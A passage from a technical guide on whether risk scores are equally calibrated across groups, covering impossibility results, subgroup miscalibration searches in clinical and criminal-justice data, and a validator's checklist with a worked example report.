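Label bias can also create an apparent calibration gap between groups. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records that over-predicted rearrest for white offenders relative to Black offenders. If 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, and were distributed across the scores in a particular way, the score could be equally calibrated for actual reoffending in both groups. Lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data might then introduce a bias.

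When the bounds are too wide to support a conclusion, recording more outcomes can narrow them. A lender, for example, can lend to a few applicants it would normally reject. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which derives bounds on the risk of extreme losses from selected data, ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty recording each one would remove relative to its cost. For a plot by group, the most useful outcomes to record are probably those of people who score near the decision threshold in the group with the most missing outcomes.

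## What matching curves do not establish

Errors inside a plotted group can cancel out, and the model may treat one group much worse than another, even when the group curves coincide, the recorded outcome is the right one, and every group is large.

### Scores that ignore information

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants without using race, so it estimates default risk from postcode alone. This works if Black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often and Black applicants tend to live where defaults are common. The scores are then calibrated for both groups, and the bank can cite them when it refuses creditworthy people. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

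Suppose there are two postcodes, North and South. Applicants with steady incomes and clean credit histories have a 5 percent risk of default, and all others have a 35 percent risk. In both groups, the lower-risk applicants make up 90 percent of applicants in North and 50 percent in South, so the default rate is 8 percent in North and 20 percent in South. The bank lends to anyone whose score is below 15 percent. Group A has 800 applicants in North and 200 in South, and group B has 200 in North and 800 in South.

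| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans if the score uses only the postcode | 800 | 200 |
| Loans if the score uses income and credit history | 820 | 580 |
| Steady applicants whom the postcode score turns away | 100 of 820 | 400 of 580 |

With both scores, both groups' curves lie on the diagonal. The bank itself does worse using the postcode, making 1,000 loans with 80 defaults instead of 1,400 loans with 70. A cruder score would give every applicant their group's default rate, 10.4 percent for A and 17.6 percent for B. That score would also be calibrated for both groups, but the bank would lend to everyone in A and nobody in B.

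Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that an inexperienced developer can do the same harm unintentionally by leaving out an important predictor. As with kidney disease in the earlier example, the group curves reveal the omission only if the missing information differs between the groups among people with the same score. Otherwise a validator has to refit the model with the missing information and check whether its predictions improve. Here the mean squared error in B would fall from 0.143 to 0.123.

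### Categories that match although the cut points differ

Many tools report risk only as low, medium or high. Suppose a court's tool calculates every defendant's risk correctly and then sorts the defendants like this:

| Risk | People in A | Category in A | People in B | Category in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | Low | 350 | Low |
| 0.2 | 150 | Medium | 0 | – |
| 0.3 | 0 | – | 200 | Medium |
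| 0.4 | 150 | Medium | 150 | High |
| 0.5 | 150 | High | 0 | – |
| 0.7 | 150 | High | 300 | High |

In both groups, 10 percent of the low category, 30 percent of the medium and 60 percent of the high reoffend, so a plot of the three categories shows identical curves. But the high category starts at a risk of 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If the court detains everyone in that category, it jails 150 members of B with a risk of 0.4 and releases 150 members of A with the same risk.

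If the high category instead starts at 0.5 for everyone, the 150 members of B move to medium. B's outcome rates become 34 percent for medium and 70 percent for high, while A's stay at 30 and 60. The curves no longer match, even though the cut points do, because B's high-risk members are further above the cut point than A's. A validator who sees only the categories would therefore approve the unequal cut points and object to the equal ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe both effects and urge caution in judging the calibration of coarse scores. If the developer will share the underlying probabilities, the validator can use them to settle the question.

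Even when every score is the person's true probability, a single cut-off generally leaves the flagged members of two groups with different outcome rates, as Benger and Ligett (2026) note in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. They give an algorithm that makes the two groups' rates match, both among flagged people and among unflagged people, with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. It requires each person's group as an input and may decide some cases at random. In the court example, lowering the rate in B's high category from 70 to 60 percent would mean adding lower-risk members of B, which is how the double standard arose.

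### Equal curves with unequal errors

Another example model gives only the scores 0.1 and 0.6. It is calibrated for both of two groups, again called A and B, with 1,000 members each. In A, 80 percent of members score 0.1 and 20 percent score 0.6. In B, 40 percent score 0.1 and 60 percent score 0.6. A court flags everyone who scores 0.6. The false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the court flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the event whom it does not flag.

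| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.1 (with the event) | 800 (80) | 400 (40) |
| People with a score of 0.6 (with the event) | 200 (120) | 600 (360) |
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| Outcome rate among flagged people | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800, or 10% | 240 of 600, or 40% |
| False negative rate | 80 of 200, or 40% | 40 of 400, or 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in B as in A. Chouldechova shows how this leads to unequal punishment. If flagged defendants spend 30 days in jail and unflagged defendants spend none, those who would not reoffend spend an average of 3 days in jail in A and 12 in B.

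### The impossibility results

Chouldechova proves that such differences are unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the outcome rate among its flagged members, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

This gives 0.25 · 0.667 · 0.6 = 0.10 for A and 0.667 · 0.667 · 0.9 = 0.40 for B. Two groups with the same PPV but different base rates cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, except in extreme cases such as a model whose flags are always right.

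Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for the scores themselves, without a cut-off. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who have the event, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the features predict outcomes perfectly. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges.

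A short calculation shows why. Let m₁ be the average score of a group's members who have the event and m₀ the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, which rearranges to

p · (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) · m₀.

If two groups have the same m₁ and m₀, this equation gives them the same p, unless prediction is perfect (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0). In the example, m₁ is 0.40 in A and 0.55 in B, and m₀ is 0.15 in A and 0.30 in B.

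Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

### An identity that measures the conflict

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how large the departures from the three conditions must be. Their identity holds for any yes-or-no outcome and any score whose pooled curve is calibrated:

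w₀·d₀ + w₁·d₁ + Σ_s v_s·g_s = MSE · (q₁ − q₀).

The terms are:

- g_s is the outcome gap at score s, B's outcome rate minus A's.
- d₁ is the average score of B's members who have the event minus that of A's members who have it, and d₀ is the same difference among people without the event.
- v_s, w₁ and w₀ are weights. Each is the share of the population in the set concerned (people with score s, people with the event, people without it), multiplied by b(1 − b), where b is B's share of that set. A set that contains only one group therefore has a weight of zero.
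- MSE is the score's mean squared error.
- q₁ is B's share of the people who have the event, and q₀ is B's share of those who do not.

In the example with two scores and groups of equal size, 30 percent of the 2,000 people have the event. The two sides agree:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Σ v_s·g_s | Both outcome gaps are zero | 0 |
| w₀·d₀ | 0.70 · 3/7 · 4/7 · (0.30 − 0.15) | 0.0257 |
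| w₁·d₁ | 0.30 · 2/3 · 1/3 · (0.55 − 0.40) | 0.0100 |
| Left side | Sum of the three terms | 0.0357 |
| Right side | 0.15 · (2/3 − 3/7) | 0.0357 |

Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget". The data fix q₁ and q₀, so a developer can shrink the budget only by making the score more accurate. Changing the model without changing its accuracy only moves the total from one term to another. If a developer made the average scores equal at the same MSE, the outcome gaps would have to account for all 0.0357. The v weights add up to at most 0.25 here, so B's outcome rate would exceed A's by at least 14 percentage points at some score.

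The same arithmetic applies to the running example from the second section, where the model under-predicts for B and over-predicts for A. Its budget is 0.0214, with 0.0168 from outcome gaps and 0.0046 from differences in average score. Replacing each score with the group's own outcome rate closes the gaps and lowers the budget slightly, to 0.0210, but the part from differences in average score more than quadruples and now makes up the whole budget.

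In tests on COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that the total fell as they gave their models more features. Standard methods for making models fairer tended to reduce one kind of inequality, increase another and raise the total. But the identity adds signed terms, so large departures in opposite directions can cancel and leave a small total. When base rates are equal, the budget is zero, but the curves can still differ if the average scores differ in the opposite direction.

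### Equal error rates at one cut-off

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that each impossibility result requires both calibration and equal error rates from a single output, either the score or the decision. A developer can sometimes avoid this conflict by building a calibrated score that produces decisions with equal error rates across groups at one fixed cut-off.

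Suppose the court in the example flags everyone with a score of at least 0.3. The developer picks about 185 of A's low scorers at random and gives them and A's 200 high scorers the same score, 0.36, which is their average risk. In B, the developer picks about 138 high scorers at random and gives them and the 400 low scorers their average risk, 0.23. Every score is still calibrated in both groups, and the false positive and false negative rates are now both 31 percent in each group.

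This averages over people whose risks differ, as the bank did. The court now detains 185 people with a risk of 10 percent and releases 138 with a risk of 60 percent. The balance also depends on the cut-off. At 0.5, the new scores would flag nobody in group A and about 460 people in group B.

Matching curves are compatible with equal error rates as well as with very unequal ones. Reich and Vijaykumar's method produces the most accurate scores that are calibrated and give groups equal error rates. Applied to COMPAS scores with a cut-off of 0.54, it removed the racial differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. In a simulation of lending based on survey data, the most accurate model approved 79.5 percent of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. Their method approved 72.7 percent of creditworthy applicants in both groups and raised the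 lender's loss by about 3 percent. Leaving out sensitive features, a common alternative, raised the loss by 14 percent and lowered the approval rates to 60.3 and 51.8 percent.

### Which criterion matters

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that a score should mean the same thing for everyone and that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. Suppose a teacher grades two sections of a course. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B; in the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, a fifth of the Bs that the teacher gives should have been As. The teacher therefore wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in the first section (10 percent) and 4 of the 10 in the second (40 percent), the same rates as in the court example. A student who wrongly got a B in the second section can complain about the mistake, but has no reason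 to wish to be in the first section, where the teacher would have graded the paper the same way.

Inflated scores are different, because they give people a reason to wish the court had judged them as members of the other group. Long also imagines using COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher score threshold for Black defendants, which hardly anyone would call fair.

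The grading example does not explain why so many good papers in the second section look like Bs. If the teacher is bad at recognising good work by those students, the students have a complaint even though the grades are calibrated. Long accepts that calibration is not enough and that people can object to a procedure that is less accurate than it needs to be.

People who put error rates first, as ProPublica did, start with the defendants who would not reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues write that such people in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools, but it did not pass. The bank example supports this side. With the postcode score, the bank turns away 18 percent of the applicants in A who would repay and 78 percent of those in B, a difference the matching curves do not show.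 But the score that uses income and credit history still turns away 13 percent in A and 33 percent in B, so a gap in error rates alone can't show whether the lender ignored useful information.

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a group's false positive rate can fall without helping anyone. Suppose the police start arresting members of B for minor drug offences, and 600 new defendants who pose no risk come to court and are released. B's false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, although the court jails the same people as before. In the Broward County data, they could also equalise the rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, but this required lowering the AUC for those defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

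Separate thresholds are a less wasteful way to equalise the rates. If detention is worthwhile from a risk of 25 percent, the best pair of thresholds in those data is about 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. (The paper prints them the other way round, but its discussion fits only this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk is too low to justify detention and release some Black defendants whose risk is high enough to justify it. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups could end up worse off, because most violent crime happens within communities.

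Defenders can answer these objections to forcing error rates to be equal by arguing that the rates still matter, because when courts needlessly jail many members of one community, each further case may do more damage there. Long agrees and accepts that this could justify a higher threshold for that community.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would choose policies by their consequences instead of aiming to satisfy formal criteria. In many cases that means estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and treating people with the same risk alike. In the court example, a threshold of 0.3 implies that detaining one person does as much harm as 0.3 of a crime. Detaining the 185 low-risk members of A and releasing the 138 high-risk members of B would then do as much harm as about 78 crimes, which is a third of the benefit of using the original scores.

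Formal criteria may not offer a neutral way to settle disagreements about values. In a 2023 expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel and three co-authors simulate a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They impose five formal criteria, one at a time. In each case, some policy that violates the criterion would admit a class that is both better prepared and more diverse than the one admitted under it. All five are causal criteria, about what would have happened under a different decision or to someone of a different race, and none of them is calibration of a score.

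Adding more criteria does not help either, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026). The paper proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail another. This is because each test compares one average between the groups, and two different distributions can agree on any finite number of averages. However, the theorem counts every difference between the groups as possible unfairness, even a harmless one such as a different mix of ages.

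Weighing consequences is difficult mainly because someone has to decide how bad a needless month in jail is compared with a crime, and the answer can change the policy. A court can check curves or error rates without settling that question, but any threshold it picks for acting on a score implies an answer.

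## Looking for groups that nobody named

A group's curve is an average, so it can hide differences within the group, just as the pooled curve can hide differences between groups. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in 418,000 emergency department visits at a Boston hospital. Patients could give a broad category such as "Asian" or a detailed one such as "Asian – Chinese", which made 26 detailed groups within four broad ones. They tested five risk scores on three outcomes (admission to hospital, death or a rapid transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within three days). Performance often varied more among the detailed groups within one broad category than among the four broad categories. For all three outcomes, models trained on the hospital's own data did significantly worse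 for Brazilian patients than for the White category as a whole, which includes them in these records.

That study mainly measured ranking and error rates, not calibration. Movva and colleagues report that calibration error also varied significantly, but noise inflates calibration error in small groups, and some of these were small (250 Cuban patients, for example). There is more direct evidence on PREVENT, the American cardiovascular equations. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* reports a slope of 0.84 for Asian patients overall, 0.99 for Asian Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients, where a slope below 1 means over-prediction.

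Detailed labels help only where someone has recorded them. In Boston, 92 percent of White and 83 percent of Black patients gave only the broad category. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, 24 percent of Asian patients had no more specific ethnicity on record. The people whose risk a model gets wrong may also share only a combination of age, illness and treatment that nobody has listed as a group. Several methods therefore search the data for such groups.

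### Calibration in a whole family of groups

Multicalibration, a standard that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends calibration within groups to a large family of groups, which may overlap. For a family F it requires

P(Y=1 | S=s, member of g) = s, for every score s and every group g in F.

If the family F contains only two groups, women and men, this is ordinary calibration by sex. If F contains a group for every combination of predictor values, it is strong calibration. Useful families lie in between, such as all groups defined by up to three features.

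Even that family is large. Ten yes-or-no features give 20 groups defined by one feature, 180 defined by two and 960 defined by three, or 1,160 in all. With ten bins each, an auditor has 11,600 points to check, and a perfectly calibrated model would fail about 580 of them by chance at the 5 percent level. Each added feature also makes the groups smaller. If it halves them, a group defined by three features contains 1,250 of 10,000 people, and one defined by all ten contains about ten.

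An audit against this standard takes a family of groups as its input and returns the groups that fail. It says nothing about groups outside the family. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* objects that for text and images the regions where a model errs may not match any category that people could list in advance. (Developers also use multicalibration as a target when they repair a model, which is a separate use.)

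### Testing whether any badly calibrated group exists

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, ask an easier question: is there any group, however defined, for which the model's error exceeds a tolerance τ? Their test uses the scores, outcomes and features of people the model has not seen. To look for under-prediction, it goes through four steps:

1. Use some of these people to train several models that predict, from the features, how far the true risk exceeds s + τ. Call the predicted excess e.
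2. Among the remaining people, list those with a positive e, from the largest to the smallest.
3. Go down the list with a running total of (y − s − τ) · e and note its highest point. Repeat this for each of the models from step 1 and keep the highest peak.
4. Simulate new outcomes as if everyone's risk were exactly s + τ, and find the peak again. Do this many times. If the real peak is higher than 95 percent of the simulated ones, conclude that a badly calibrated group exists.

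Suppose the list has 1,000 people, all with a score of 0.20. The first 200 belong to a group with an outcome rate of 0.32, and the model is right for the other 800. The tolerance is 0.025, and we leave out the weights e for simplicity. Each of the first 200 people adds 0.095 on average, so the total climbs to 19. Each of the others then subtracts 0.025 on average, and the total ends at −1. A test of the final total would miss the group, but the peak reveals it, and the position of the peak suggests how large the group is.

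Feng and colleagues applied the test to a model that predicts death within a year, using records from a San Francisco hospital. They trained the model on 250,000 patients and tested it on samples of 4,000 to 8,000 others, with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. The test found under-prediction in up to 100 percent of samples, more than five times the share for the older tests they compared it with. They found little evidence of over-prediction. The running total rose steeply and then dropped, as it does when a small group is very badly calibrated. Follow-up curves suggested that this group was patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40 percent.

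The formal result is only a yes or no, so a group found by inspecting the curves afterwards still needs its own test. A "no" may also mean that the models in step 1 were poor. The San Francisco model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and other random forests were bad at finding its errors, presumably because it had already learned what trees can learn from the data. Kernel logistic regression, a different kind of model, found them more often. Trying several kinds of model reduces the test's power only slightly, since power falls with the logarithm of their number.

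### Trees and maps of local error

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* describes a search for groups that can be described in words. The search takes one feature at a time, such as age, and compares the share of all events below each age with the share of all predicted risk below it. If people under 60 have 30 percent of the events but only 20 percent of the predicted risk, the model under-predicts for them relative to everyone else. The procedure picks the feature with the strongest evidence of a mismatch and splits the data where that mismatch is largest. It then repeats the search inside each part, producing a tree whose final branches are the groups.

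In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real error, the tree made a split in 4.8 percent of runs, close to the intended 5 percent. It found the features behind a large planted error 92 percent of the time, but those behind a small one only 6 percent. The tree was also applied to six models of 30-day mortality, using data from GUSTO-I, the trial in heart-attack patients. The models had similar AUCs and generally good overall calibration, but one under-predicted deaths in a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and a long time to relief after treatment. The same model over-predicted deaths in a group of 5,993 American patients with less severe heart attacks.

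The tree tests one feature at a time, so it can miss errors that cancel out at the first split. If a model over-predicts for young women and old men and under-predicts for young men and old women, the mismatch may not show up by age or sex alone. The tree also compares shares, so it misses an error that multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, although the pooled curve would show that error.

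*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* estimates the error at every point instead of sorting people into groups. A neural network places each input on a map so that inputs with similar errors lie close together. The estimated error at an input x is a weighted average over the training examples:

error(x) = Σ_i K(x, i) · (y_i − s_i) / Σ_i K(x, i),

where the weight K(x, i) shrinks as example i gets further from x on the map. If every example had a place of its own, each "average" would be a single noisy outcome, so the training penalises maps that leave examples with too few neighbours.

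The paper applied this method to 12 language models on four datasets, for a total of 48 combinations. In 18 of them, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions (over-confident or under-confident) was at least 0.06 higher than the error over all the test examples. Those regions held 41 percent of the test examples on average.

### Pockets of similar patients

Modenesi and colleagues search for groups and formally test what they find. They sort people into "pockets" whose members are alike in the features that predict the outcome. Their audit uses features, outcomes and the model's predictions, plus a recorded attribute such as race for comparisons between groups. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, which developers often keep secret.

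1. Divide the data at random by whole units, such as hospitals: 40 percent for fitting any models, 30 percent for discovery and 30 percent for the audit.
2. On the discovery data, train a random forest to predict the outcome. Each tree sorts people into final sets called leaves, and two people count as similar if they share a leaf in many trees. Features that don't help to predict the outcome have little influence on this similarity.
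3. Link people who are among each other's 30 nearest neighbours, and divide the resulting network into tightly linked communities. These are the pockets.
4. Make a second set of pockets by clustering people on their features, each weighted by its coefficient in a linear or logistic regression. This catches errors that follow one strong predictor, which the forest tends to blur.
5. Freeze both sets, assign the audit patients to pockets, and measure the errors there.

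For each pocket c, the audit estimates two quantities:

μ_c = mean of (prediction − outcome) in pocket c,

δ_c = the mean of (prediction − outcome) for one group in pocket c, minus that for the other group.

A positive μ means the model over-predicts in that pocket, and a nonzero δ means it errs differently for the two groups there. Because the pockets don't depend on the model's errors, the same set can be used to compare several models.

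Modenesi and colleagues limit false alarms across dozens of pockets by simulating data with no error anywhere. They record the largest estimate in each simulation, measured in standard errors, and choose a multiplier q that this maximum rarely exceeds. The interval for each pocket is its estimate plus or minus q standard errors. For 20 independent pockets at the 5 percent level, q would be about 3.0, instead of the 1.96 used for a single pocket. The simulations vary whole hospitals together, so the intervals account for patients at the same hospital being similar. Pockets with too little data, such as fewer than 100 patients in either group, appear in the report as untested.

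Each method was tested in simulations with planted errors and scored by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is highest when the method flags all the affected people and nobody else. In 17 scenarios, the error affected one demographic group within one region of the data. The audit's F1 was 0.17 to 0.35 higher than that of the best alternative way of forming groups in 15 of these scenarios. It was indistinguishable from the best alternative in one scenario and lower in the other, where risk was high at both low and high values of a feature but the model erred at only one end.

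In 15 other scenarios, the error affected everyone in a region. The audit beat every alternative in 12 of them when the error was small (5 percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes), but in only 8 when it was twice as large. It did badly when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, because its pockets don't take such features into account. In one of these scenarios it scored 0.43, while a grouping learned from the model's errors scored 0.75. All the groupings went through the same statistical test, so the results show which grouping works best within this audit, but not that the audit beats published search tools.

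### Where the model errs, and for whom

The pockets make it possible to separate two causes of a gap between groups. Suppose 60 percent of women and 20 percent of men belong to a pocket of very sick patients, and everyone else belongs to a healthier pocket. Two models under-predict risk by these amounts:

| | Very sick women | Very sick men | Healthier women | Healthier men | All women | All men |
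|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Model 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The two models have the same average error for each sex, but for different reasons. Model 1 makes the same error for women and men who are equally sick, and its average error is larger for women because more of them are very sick. Better predictions for very sick patients would close the gap and help men too. Model 2 makes different errors for equally sick women and men, so the developer should look for a cause that differs by sex, such as a missing predictor or a biased outcome.

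In the synthetic care-management data (48,784 patient-years), which contained both causes, Modenesi and colleagues converted the commercial cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. On average it predicted 1.35 conditions where patients had 1.36, so it passed the overall check, but it was wrong in all five pockets from the forest. It under-predicted by 0.78 conditions among patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and over-predicted by 0.19 to 0.72 in the four healthier pockets. The second set of pockets isolated the sickest 3 percent, who had 7.7 conditions where the score predicted 4.3.

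The score under-predicted the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. The high-blood-pressure pocket held 49 percent of Black patient-years and 33 percent of White patient-years. Based on these figures, that difference in shares would explain roughly 0.2 of the 0.65. Most of the rest probably comes from gaps between similar Black and White patients, which the audit flagged in three of the five pockets. In the high-blood-pressure pocket, the gap was 0.61, with a joint interval from 0.31 to 0.92.

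The audit flagged no gap by race in any pocket for a model trained to predict illness instead of cost, though a small overall gap of 0.13 remained. It is also useful to check more than one attribute, because a model trained on cost over-predicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and the audit flagged this gap in every forest pocket.

### An intensive-care score

Hospitals use the APACHE IVa score to compare their intensive-care death rates with the rates expected for their patients. Other researchers had already reported that it over-predicts deaths. Modenesi and colleagues tried to find out for which patients, using 20,923 stays in 40 hospitals whose data had not been used to form the pockets.

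| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Over-prediction, in points (joint interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% | 2.9 (0.9 to 4.8) |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% | 3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% | 4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |

The low-risk and moderate-risk pockets have nearly the same predicted death rate, but the actual death rate was more than twice as high in the moderate-risk pocket, so no correction that uses only the score could fix both. Lowering everyone's odds until the overall rate matched would cut the moderate-risk pocket's predicted rate to about 4 percent, well below the 5.4 percent who died.

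This analysis was exploratory, because the researchers added it after they had seen the audit data. The result for ventilated patients would disappear at the stricter level that their simulations suggest for patients clustered in hospitals, but the low-risk result would remain. The researchers did not test a fourth pocket, of neurological patients, because one hospital supplied more than a fifth of its stays. The audit flagged no gap between Black and White patients, but it had enough data to compare them in only two pockets.

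### What a search costs

Searching for groups makes false alarms more likely, and the safeguards don't always hold. In simulations with 150 clusters of related patients and no real error, the audit by Modenesi and colleagues flagged a local error in 9.1 percent of runs instead of 5 percent. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* measured the risk for its own method by training on shuffled outcomes, which carry no information about where a model errs. For one language model, the search still found a region whose calibration error was 0.063 above the overall error, nearly half the gap of 0.135 found with the real outcomes. For three of the six combinations tested this way, the gap with shuffled outcomes was practically zero. Anyone who reports the worst group from a search should report this comparison too.

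Testing on separate data gives trustworthy results but leaves less data for both training and testing. In simulations based on the intensive-care records, about 70 percent of the patients with a planted error fell into groups too small to test when the audit used entirely new hospitals. Dividing the data by stay instead of by hospital cut that to 13 percent, but such an audit applies only to future patients of the same hospitals. Feng and colleagues also offer a version of their test that uses every patient's data for both training and testing, in turn, but its guarantee against false alarms holds only in large samples.

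Using smaller pockets narrows down where an error is, but leaves less data in each pocket to measure it. An audit of hospital readmissions found 37 pockets, of which 20 had enough data to compare Black and White patients. It flagged none of them. But only 9 percent of Black patients' stays were in pockets where the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 percentage points. In the intensive-care audit, which had two large pockets, that figure was 98 percent for a newly trained model.

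A group that a computer finds may also be hard to describe. The tree gives explicit rules, but the paper calls its estimates exploratory because they come from the same data that suggested the groups. The pockets' names only summarize their typical members, so a doctor can't tell from a name whether a patient belongs, although software can assign new patients to a pocket and send those in a flagged one for review. The learned map is even harder to describe. Two maps trained from different random starting points agreed on whether the model was over-confident or under-confident for only 79 to 91 percent of inputs, depending on the model and dataset.

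Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out within a group. A search also can't use information that nobody recorded. If the records list Brazilian patients only as White, a search can find the model's errors for them only if some other recorded feature distinguishes them from other White patients.

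## Questions for the validator, and what to do when the curves diverge

A validator usually starts with what the developers send, often one calibration curve for everyone and perhaps an AUC for each group. To answer each of the ten questions below, the developers need to supply a specific document or figure missing from such a package. The first four don't require outcome rates, so a validator can send a model back before anyone plots them.

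| | Question | Ask for | Hold up approval if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What decision does the score lead to, and at what threshold? | The written treatment, lending or release policy | Nobody has fixed a threshold |
| 2 | Which outcome did the developers count? | The definition, with record codes and follow-up window, and a plot with a second outcome | The outcome is a stand-in, such as cost or arrest, and nobody has checked another |
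| 3 | Who received a score but is missing from the plot? | A count by group, from everyone scored to everyone plotted | Losses differ between groups and the report gives no bounds |
| 4 | Which groups did the developers compare, and who chose them? | A dated analysis plan | The list dates from after the results, or omits a large group that the site serves |
| 5 | What are the bins, and how many people and events does each contain? | A table of cut points and counts for each group | The report has a picture but no counts |
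| 6 | How large is the biggest gap near the threshold? | The group curves with the threshold marked | A group's score and its outcome rate are on opposite sides of the threshold |
| 7 | How large a gap can the data rule out? | The interval for the difference, and a margin chosen in advance | The report says "no significant difference" but the interval extends beyond the margin |
| 8 | Do the curves agree across sites and years? | Results for each site and year | All the data come from one site, or the gap changes direction between sites |
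| 9 | What did the developers try and not report? | A log of every grouping, binning rule and model version | There is no log, or it lists comparisons that the report omits |
| 10 | Who will redraw the plot after deployment? | A plan with a name, a date and the gap that triggers action | Nobody has the job, or the site does not record groups and outcomes |

For question 5, Riley and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 100 events for an external validation and a later proposal of 200 for assessing calibration. They also describe a review of 78 validation studies, 46 percent of which had fewer than 100 events. The minimums are for a single curve, so a plot by group needs about that many events in the smallest group.

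Pooled results can also hide differences between sites. The QRISK2 paper reported only a combined result for the 176 general practices used to test the model. Riley and colleagues split a later validation into 364 practices and found that the AUC in a new practice could range from 0.76 to 0.88. They plotted each practice's result against its number of events. Results from small practices vary widely by chance, so the practices to investigate are those outside the range expected for their size. The same kind of plot works for observed-to-expected ratios.

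The plan for question 10 has to include a record of who received treatment, since successful treatment can make the model seem to over-predict.

### A validation report on groups A and B

Suppose the developers of the model for groups A and B offer it to a clinic that treats patients with a predicted risk of at least 30 percent. They send the pooled curve, which lies on the diagonal, and the AUCs, 0.64 for A and 0.65 for B. The validator asks the ten questions and writes this report, in which the details about follow-up, hospitals and the log are new inventions:

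1. Decision: treatment from a predicted risk of 30 percent, under a written policy. No objection.
2. Outcome: a diagnosis within one year, confirmed by the same test in both groups. No objection.
3. Missing people: 10,300 people received a score and 10,000 have a recorded outcome. Both groups lost 3 percent. No objection.
4. Groups: the plan named A and B before the analysis. It does not divide B by age or sex, so errors within B could still cancel out.
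5. Bins and counts: each of the three scores is its own bin. The smallest number of people in any bin is 300, and the smallest number of events is 114. No objection.
6. Gap near the threshold: at a score of 0.20, the outcome rate is 17 percent in A and 32 percent in B. The clinic would leave 600 members of B untreated although their rate is above its threshold. Objection.
7. Precision: the interval for that gap runs from 0.11 to 0.19, and the clinic's margin is 0.05. Objection.
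8. Sites and years: B's outcome rate at a score of 0.20 was 31 percent at one hospital and 33 percent at the other. All the data come from one year, and two hospitals are too few to predict a third.
9. Unreported work: the log lists a version with group membership as a predictor. The developers dropped it because it raised the overall AUC only from 0.66 to 0.68, and they never drew its group curves. Objection.
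10. After deployment: nobody has the task of redrawing the plot. Objection.

The model is not approved. The developers may resubmit it with recalibrated scores, tested on patients whose records they did not use for the recalibration. The clinic must name the person who will redraw the plot after a year.

Another validator might reasonably let a clinic with no other model use this one until the repair is ready. The model clearly under-predicts for B, but the interval for B's outcome rate at a score of 0.20 runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the true rate could be just below the threshold. Even at 32 percent, treating those 600 people would bring little net benefit at this threshold.

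### Published checklists

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) contains 11 questions about six sources of bias. The questions cover every stage of a model, from the choice of outcome to how people use the score, and only one concerns validation by group. Wang and colleagues tried the checklist on four well-known models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Researchers had tested all four on outside data, but no study had compared the models' performance for Black and White patients.

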